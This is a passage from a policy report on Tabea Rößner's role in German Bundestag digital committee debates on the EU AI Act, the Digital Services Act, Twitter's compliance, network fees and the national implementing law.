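Rößner also used both of the Greens' question slots. She first asked Helberger whether the AI Act could include graduated duties like those in the Digital Services Act, which are strictest for services with at least 45 million users in the EU. Helberger saw good reasons to treat very large providers differently, but did not endorse that number and did not want to exempt small providers altogether. Rößner then asked whether the risk reports required for Microsoft's search engine Bing, which now included ChatGPT, would reveal anything about ChatGPT itself. Helberger hoped so, but said that the public could not leave risk assessment to Microsoft and Google.

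Drawing on her background in media policy, Rößner next asked whether foundation models could gain power over public opinion. Helberger replied that the models could not, but that the companies behind them might, especially if they also owned search engines or social networks. She advised using media concentration law to address this and was very wary of new rules for the media sector.

In the second round Rößner asked Hacker three questions at once, starting with what Germany could do about AI-generated disinformation before the AI Act took effect. Hacker explained that the Digital Services Act applied once someone posted a text on a platform, but not when a model produced it. He suggested a temporary German law under which registered organisations would test models and report dangerous output, which developers would have to fix quickly.

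Rößner's second question was about copyright. EU law lets authors object to the use of their works for data mining, but Hacker said that there was no standard way to record an objection and that a developer could not search 20 million items by hand. Her third question was about carbon emissions. He thought the European Parliament's proposals went in the right direction but not far enough. These questions show her own priorities more clearly than her opening statement, in which she spoke for the whole committee.

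### Severe risks from advanced models

The hearings were mostly about discrimination, liability, data protection, disinformation, jobs and Europe's competitive position. In September 2022 the witnesses discussed traffic deaths and wrongful accusations of welfare fraud, but not models that could act outside human control or help someone build a weapon.

In May 2023 such risks came up only briefly. Catelijne Muller included self-replication in a list that also covered deepfakes, bias and false answers. Hacker mentioned instructions for a "biological bomb" as an example of output that testers might find. Rothe accepted that there were long-term risks, but said nobody knew what form they would take. No member followed up on these remarks.

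Domscheit-Berg asked the cybersecurity agency BSI about malicious code and attacks that manipulate a model through its input. Its vice-president, Gerhard Schabhüser, called the threat fairly high but manageable, and doubted that the draft dealt with it in much depth. Domscheit-Berg also asked whether authorities should test foundation models before release, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had suggested to the US Senate. Catelijne Muller said they should. She had told members earlier that society could wait, just as people would go without a car if engineers could not build one with brakes.

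Wachter gave a reason for concentrating on familiar harms. She told Marvi that AI was not an alien that people had to beg to adopt their values, because developers built values into it with every design decision. That is a good argument for scrutinising training data and the people who choose it, but it is less useful for dealing with abilities that developers did not intend and discover only after training, the kind of risk Catelijne Muller had in mind.

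At the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, Germany and other countries signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI models. Two weeks later, the committee, chaired by Rößner, debated the government's report on the summit together with a CDU/CSU motion on the AI Act. According to the Bundestag's minutes, the agenda allowed one five-minute statement from two ministries and two rounds of three minutes for each parliamentary group, or about forty minutes for both subjects. The committee then took note of the report.

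### The opposition's motions

The CDU/CSU motion called for Germany to take a committed and "innovation-friendly" part in shaping the Act. The Left had introduced its own motion for stricter rules. The party used Article 23 of the Basic Law, which lets the Bundestag give the government an opinion that it must take into account in EU negotiations. The coalition had enough seats to reject both motions.

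The committee debated the Left's motion on 8 November 2023, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 48. Sitzung* (2023). The Left wanted an authority to test high-risk systems before sale, a ban on biometric identification and emotion recognition, and high-risk status for all foundation models. Petra Sitte accused the government of defending the single market better than fundamental rights. She said it was letting facial recognition in "through the back door" by accepting its use on recorded images.

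All five other groups declined to support the motion. Kemmer thought it made no sense to classify a model without knowing its use, and defended emotion recognition in some settings, such as a project for autistic children. Funke-Kaiser said the motion would drive foundation model development out of Europe. Marvi agreed with the Left on transparency, labelling and training, but called the text half-baked.

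Rößner took part by video link and spoke for the Greens, while Kassautzki chaired. When Kemmer complained that the Left only wanted regulation, she replied that companies needed clear rules. She said that only about 15 per cent of them used AI, and that more would if they had legal certainty. Rothe had told her committee the opposite in May, saying that regulation was driving founders and investors abroad. But much of his complaint was about drafts that kept changing, and a finished law could remove that uncertainty even if it also added costs.

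Rößner said it was right to ban facial recognition in public spaces and emotion recognition, and noted that her group and the Left largely agreed. She also supported a public register of AI systems used by the administration. She opposed classifying all foundation models as high-risk and called for a more balanced and flexible solution. She backed a proposal by the Greens in the European Parliament for graduated rules similar to those of the Digital Services Act. She had raised this idea with Helberger six months earlier.

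Rößner's statement on biometric surveillance did not address Sitte's main charge, because it did not distinguish between live and later identification. The government did make this distinction. Anna Christmann of the Economic Affairs Ministry, also a Green, said that EU law had to rule out live remote identification in public spaces. The government took a "more differentiated" view of identification from recordings and had not yet agreed on a position. Angela Müller had warned the committee about this gap more than a year earlier.

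### The agreement of December 2023

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, and the committee discussed it in public five days later. In the final weeks of negotiations, Germany, France and Italy had jointly opposed detailed legal duties for general-purpose models and proposed that developers commit themselves to codes of conduct. Brantner defended this initiative before the committee. It matched Wissing's wish to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Brantner shared this principle, despite the dispute over which ministry spoke for Germany.

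The agreement followed it only in part. Most of the Act still regulates uses, but providers of general-purpose models must document those models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

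The result was closer to Hacker's first level and to Wachter's clay than to what Andrulis had asked for. It also resembled the graduated approach that Rößner favoured, although its threshold is based on computing power rather than the number of users. Members of the European Parliament had pressed for such rules themselves, so the resemblance is not evidence that she influenced the result.

### Who should enforce the Act

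The Act left each member state to choose its own supervisory authorities. The committee held a hearing on this national leeway on 15 May 2024, but members had been asking about supervision since the first hearing. In 2022 Marvi asked whether every country could find enough qualified staff, or whether the EU should pool its expertise. Bühler called the question central to the Act's success and said governments had to settle it in advance. Glauner predicted that some member states would not enforce the law at all, and that Germany's federal and state authorities would disagree about what it meant, as they already did over data protection.

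Kelber offered in May 2023 to take on part of the work. His office already had to examine AI systems that processed personal data, so it could check other requirements at the same time and avoid duplication. However, many high-risk systems are also products, such as medical devices, that other authorities already supervise.

The Left's motion would have required the government to name an authority and budget for it immediately. Marvi objected that nobody could design the authority properly before the text was final. The objection was reasonable a month before the agreement, but waiting left little time afterwards. By December Rößner was already worried about the number of authorities involved.

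Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The German implementing bill did not reach a hearing until March 2026, after Rößner had left the Bundestag.

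## Online platforms and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online platforms in the EU deal with illegal content and other risks. It leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws. Platforms must let users report content and must respond to the reports. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks they create, for instance for minors or elections. Several authorities share enforcement.

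| Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| National Digital Services Coordinators | Smaller services based in their country |
| Media authorities, police and prosecutors | Individual illegal posts and their authors, on platforms of any size |

The DSA applied in full from 17 February 2024, but the Commission had already taken over supervision of the first very large platforms on 25 August 2023. It can fine them up to 6 per cent of their annual turnover. The committee therefore had no say in how the Commission dealt with companies such as Meta or TikTok. It could question ministries and shape the German law that set up the national coordinator. It could also invite companies, but they did not have to come.

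### Twitter before the committee

Before the DSA, large social networks in Germany had to follow the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). When users reported illegal posts, the networks had 24 hours to remove them in clear cases and seven days in less clear ones. On 8 February 2023 the committee questioned Ronan Costello, Twitter's head of government affairs in Europe, about this law and the company's preparations for the DSA. Elon Musk had bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half the staff.

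According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 29. Sitzung* (2023), Jens Zimmermann of the SPD asked how Twitter could meet its obligations with half its moderators gone. Costello replied that Musk had promised to obey national laws, and referred to the company's latest transparency report, for July to December 2022. Zimmermann called this a bad joke. Armand Zorn and Anke Domscheit-Berg also pressed the point, but learned little except that over 150 people handled NetzDG complaints. The transparency report was weak evidence of what Twitter could do in 2023, because Musk had owned the company for only two of the six months it covered.

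Costello told Catarina dos Santos-Wintz of the CDU/CSU that software had been the first to flag 65 per cent of the content Twitter removed. He also confirmed that the moderation council Musk had announced in October did not exist. On the DSA, he said that Twitter had appointed a compliance officer, had met the Commission the week before and did not intend to fight the regulation. Zorn and Nicolas Zippelius of the CDU/CSU both asked how quickly Twitter would remove illegal posts, since the DSA sets no fixed deadlines. Costello said that the most serious cases could take a few hours or less, but gave no general figure.

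Eugen Schmidt of the AfD was worried that too many posts were being removed. He asked whether German authorities had ever urged Twitter to delete lawful posts. Costello said he did not know what his former colleagues in Germany had discussed with the authorities.

Rößner chaired the session and was also the Greens' rapporteur, the member who handled the subject for her group. She announced each change of role before asking her own questions. She asked whether Musk's amnesty for suspended accounts, about 60,000 by her information, had restored any that Twitter had blocked under the NetzDG. Costello believed the amnesty excluded accounts involved in illegal behaviour, but wanted to check.

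She also asked how researchers would get data once Twitter ended its existing access. Costello mentioned a possible fee of about $100 a month. Rößner replied that the DSA required access whatever it cost. When she asked how Twitter would find child abuse images after reportedly cancelling a contract for detection software, Costello referred to internal tools and cooperation within the industry.

At the end, speaking again as chair, Rößner said the committee was very sceptical about Twitter's compliance. She had the secretariat collect the unanswered questions and send them to Costello.

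### The lawsuit against the NetzDG

The committee then heard from the Justice Ministry in private about Twitter's lawsuit against the federal government in Cologne. Twitter objected to two sections of the NetzDG. Section 3a required networks to report certain illegal content to the Federal Criminal Police Office, and section 3b required them to review a decision to remove or keep a post if someone objected. The company argued that the federation had no power to pass these rules, that they broke EU law and that they violated its fundamental rights. Ivo Thiemrodt of the ministry rejected all three arguments.

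Press reports had suggested that the ministry had made a deal with Twitter. Thiemrodt explained that the court had asked the government not to enforce the two sections until the court ruled on Twitter's urgent application, and the government had agreed. Otherwise the court might have issued a temporary order against the government. His colleague Daniel Franz said that the ministry had made the same commitment in the cases brought by Google, Meta and TikTok.

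Rößner, again as rapporteur, asked why the government had also suspended section 3b. She said members had welcomed its review procedure because it strengthened free expression. Alexander Schäfer of the ministry answered that the companies had challenged both sections. He also corrected her assumption that Twitter was breaking the law because it no longer had a representative in Germany to receive legal documents. A Munich law firm still did this, he said, and only the company's political contacts had gone.

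Schäfer shared the members' doubts about staffing. Only 7 per cent of the roughly 150 moderators worked for Twitter itself, and the ministry did not know whether the company was still paying the contractors who employed the rest. He said this was not enough evidence for a fine. He called the loss of fixed deadlines under the DSA a step backwards, but noted that the NetzDG had never required platforms to assess and reduce risks.

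### Network fees

Three weeks later, the committee discussed whether large online services should help pay for telecoms networks. The Commission had opened a consultation on the idea on 23 February 2023. Network operators argued that companies such as Netflix caused most of the traffic and should share the cost. Spain, France and Italy supported the operators.

Stefan Schnorr, state secretary at the Digital Ministry, set out the ministry's objections in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung* (2023). He thought the Commission's questionnaire was slanted because it asked how such a payment should work rather than whether anyone needed it. In his view, the Commission first had to show that the market had failed and then assess the consequences of intervening. He saw no market failure in Germany or the rest of Europe. German operators planned to invest €50 billion, and builders were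 working at full capacity. Some operators complained that public subsidies of €3 billion a year were crowding out their own investment.

Schnorr also saw a conflict with net neutrality, the principle that operators treat all traffic alike. If only the five or six largest companies paid, operators would be treating similar traffic differently. If everyone paid, the fee could drive smaller services out of the market. He compared the internet to the motorways, which drivers, not BMW or Audi, pay for through their taxes. He said that viewers, not Netflix, caused the traffic and already paid for their connections.

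No group defended the fee. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU and Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP asked about experience abroad. Schnorr said that the fee had failed in South Korea and reduced media diversity there, but he could not give Durz the details. Maik Außendorf of the Greens feared that services would move their servers out of Europe. Domscheit-Berg pointed out that Thierry Breton, the commissioner behind the idea, had once run the French operator Orange, but Schnorr declined to draw a conclusion.

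Asking questions for the Greens, Rößner noted that operators blamed data-heavy services for their costs, yet had sold tariffs that exempted some of these services from data limits until the regulator banned the practice. Schnorr agreed that the two positions were inconsistent. She also asked what a fee would mean for media companies, which cannot predict how much data their audiences will use. He replied that even the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF might eventually have to pay. In her closing words as chair, Rößner said that members of all groups were extremely sceptical and asked him to report this to the government.

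The debate was one-sided because members heard the operators' case only from an official who opposed it. It also did not settle Germany's position. The government had not yet agreed on a reply to the consultation, so Schnorr could speak only for his own ministry.

### Scanning private messages

On 1 March 2023, the committee held a hearing on a European Commission proposal to fight child sexual abuse online. The proposal would let courts or other authorities order messaging services to search users' private messages for abuse material. To check encrypted messages, a service would have to inspect them on the user's device or weaken the encryption.

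The experts largely agreed that this went too far. Joachim Türk of the child protection association Kinderschutzbund considered scanning private messages without suspicion neither proportionate nor effective. His objection carried particular weight because his organisation shared the proposal's aim and had no commercial interest in messaging services.

### The German implementing law

Germany needed its own law, the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz (DDG), to name a coordinator for the Digital Services Act and give it powers. The committee discussed the law's progress on 8 November 2023, when Rößner took part as a Green member rather than as chair.

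Earlier that afternoon, the committee had discussed the hatred against Israel that spread on social networks after the Hamas attack of 7 October. Armin Jungbluth of the Digital Ministry reported that Germany's state media authorities had found 244 violations in two weeks, more than 85 per cent of them on X, formerly Twitter. The Commission had already asked X, Meta and TikTok for information, and its supervisory unit had grown from 12 people to 120.

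Rößner asked about platforms too small for the Commission to supervise. Christian Meyer-Seitz of the Justice Ministry answered that the NetzDG had only covered networks with more than two million users in Germany. He said that no federal authority had an overview of the smaller ones, and that this would not change until the DSA applied in full. Rößner called this a gap in the rules.

Kluckert said that the Digital Ministry had circulated a draft DDG in August and wanted the law in place by mid-February. But the government had not settled what role to give the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the NetzDG, or the state media authorities. She assured members that a delay would leave no gap, because the EU would supervise the platforms in the meantime and German criminal law still applied. German criminal law did still apply, but her claim about EU supervision is hard to reconcile with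 how the DSA divides responsibility. The Commission supervises very large platforms, and Germany needed a coordinator for the smaller ones.

The groups also disagreed about how many authorities should be involved. Rößner wanted to include the state media authorities, partly to ensure strong protection of minors, and saw no further role for the Federal Office of Justice. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP wanted as little bureaucracy as possible, without a duty to consult every authority before each decision. Zimmermann asked Klaus Müller, president of the Federal Network Agency, whether supervision could work if three authorities shared it. According to the Bundestag's minutes, Müller said the decision was not his to make, but that fragmented supervision made the goal harder to reach. Rößner's proposal would have kept the media authorities' experience but required more coordination.

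To save time, she then asked whether the cabinet could approve the draft with the passage on the media authorities still in square brackets and leave the choice to parliament. Kluckert refused because the ministries had to agree on a text first.

Rößner also asked whether the digital committee or the ministry would choose the members of the coordinator's advisory board. Jungbluth said the current draft already left this to parliament, which Rößner welcomed.

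Domscheit-Berg, concerned about free expression, asked why the draft allowed websites to be blocked without a judge's approval. Jungbluth said the coordinator would need a court order to block a service under the DSA, but the existing German rules on liability for Wi-Fi connections did not require one, and the ministry intended to keep them.

The bill reached the committee only thirty days before the deadline of 17 February 2024. Germany missed that date, and the law took effect on 14 May. Most of the delay arose while ministries and states were arguing over responsibilities, although the committee then took another two months. Rößner signed the recommendation on behalf of the whole committee, including members who had voted against it, so what she said in November is better evidence of her own views.

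### Rößner's views on the large platforms

Rößner expanded on those views in MedienWirtschaft's *Kein Geld verdienen mit rechtswidrigen Inhalten!* (2024), an interview about the power of the largest internet companies. The magazine introduced her as chair of the committee, but she gave her own opinions. The questions were based on proposals by the media scholar Martin Andree and the lawyer Karl-Nikolaus Peifer, both of the University of Cologne.

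Rößner said that platforms should remove unlawful content and that it was unacceptable for anyone to make money from it. But she opposed treating platforms as media companies with editorial responsibility, because they would then have to check every post, which she called illusory. She preferred the existing principle that platforms must act once they know about illegal content.

These two positions are harder to combine than she suggested. A platform sells advertising around a post before anyone reports it, so a strict ban on profit would push companies towards the general checks she opposed. It could also lead them to withhold income from lawful but controversial posts, since they would lose little by being too cautious. A narrower rule would avoid much of this problem by making platforms give up their earnings from a post once an authority or court found it illegal. Rößner did not discuss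 these details.

The evidence on excessive removal is limited. In February 2023 Schäfer told the committee that the ministry had seen no sign that the NetzDG had caused it, since platforms removed most posts under their own terms. However, a company could tighten its terms to avoid fines, and the resulting removals would not appear in the figures as an effect of the law.

Rößner was more cautious about what Germany could do alone. Andree and Peifer wanted a new digital regulator, which she thought would probably require a constitutional amendment. She thought neither the federation nor the states were willing to redistribute their powers over media and digital policy. She also opposed a task force that could issue provisional rules, because she believed the executive must not make quasi-laws. At most, she thought, it could take temporary decisions in individual cases, within limits set by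 parliament.

EU law would also restrict a purely German ban on profits. The Commission supervises the largest platforms, and Ireland is usually the home country responsible for other matters. Twitter had already cited both EU law and the limits of federal power against the NetzDG.

She thought separating a platform's infrastructure from its content business was sensible in principle, but asked who would pay for the infrastructure. If content providers had to pay, the result would resemble the network fees she had opposed in committee. She was more positive about a ban on demoting posts that link to other websites. She would have liked some stricter rules in the DSA, but thought it was too early to judge the law's effect.

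### Before the 2025 election

The committee returned to the DSA on 29 January 2025, less than four weeks before the federal election. It had invited X, TikTok and Meta, but all three cancelled two days before the meeting, saying they were busy and had been invited at too short notice. Rößner, speaking as chair, said the invitation had gone out in good time. She had asked them to reconsider, but only X replied, and it refused again. She called their absence unacceptable. Zimmermann called it contempt of parliament, and dos Santos-Wintz also criticised it on behalf of the CDU/CSU.

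Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general at the Commission, gave the main report because the Commission supervised these platforms. She said it had opened ten formal proceedings and had ordered TikTok and X to preserve data about their recommendation systems. As an example of success, she cited the case of TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for spending more time on it. TikTok agreed not to introduce the reward system in Europe after the Commission threatened temporary measures.

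Müller described a stress test planned for that week. In one scenario, someone spreads an illegal, defamatory post about a leading candidate the day before the election. In another, a platform wrongly blocks a party's account. The authorities wanted to be able to reach the right people within hours in both cases.

Members disagreed more about what to expect from the companies and the United States than about the DSA. Zimmermann asked about Mark Zuckerberg's accusation that the EU practised censorship. Nikolay replied that the DSA dealt with systemic risks and did not approve or ban particular content. She added that Meta would continue to work with fact-checkers in Europe for the time being.

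Rößner, now speaking for the Greens, asked about companies that were scaling back their voluntary commitments. Nikolay confirmed that Google had withdrawn from the commitment on fact-checking. She also conceded that researchers' access to public data, which Rößner had raised with Twitter two years earlier, was still not working smoothly. Rößner ran out of time before she could ask Müller about smaller platforms, and as chair she moved on to the next group.

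Mordhorst thought the debate had paid too little attention to the new US administration. Vice-President JD Vance had threatened tariffs over European rules for platforms, and Mordhorst asked how the Commission was preparing. Nikolay had just begun to answer when Rößner interrupted her. The plenary had suspended its sitting, and the SPD and the Greens were calling special meetings of their groups. Zimmermann offered to let the others continue without his party, but Rößner ended the session because the guests could not stay much longer. Groups that had not yet spoken could submit questions in writing.

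Domscheit-Berg objected that she had requested the item and probably had the most questions. She also believed the committee had cut the speaking time, which would have left her ninety seconds. Rößner denied this and said the SPD and the Greens had put the item on the agenda, according to the Bundestag's minutes. She apologised for the abrupt end and promised written answers as quickly as possible.
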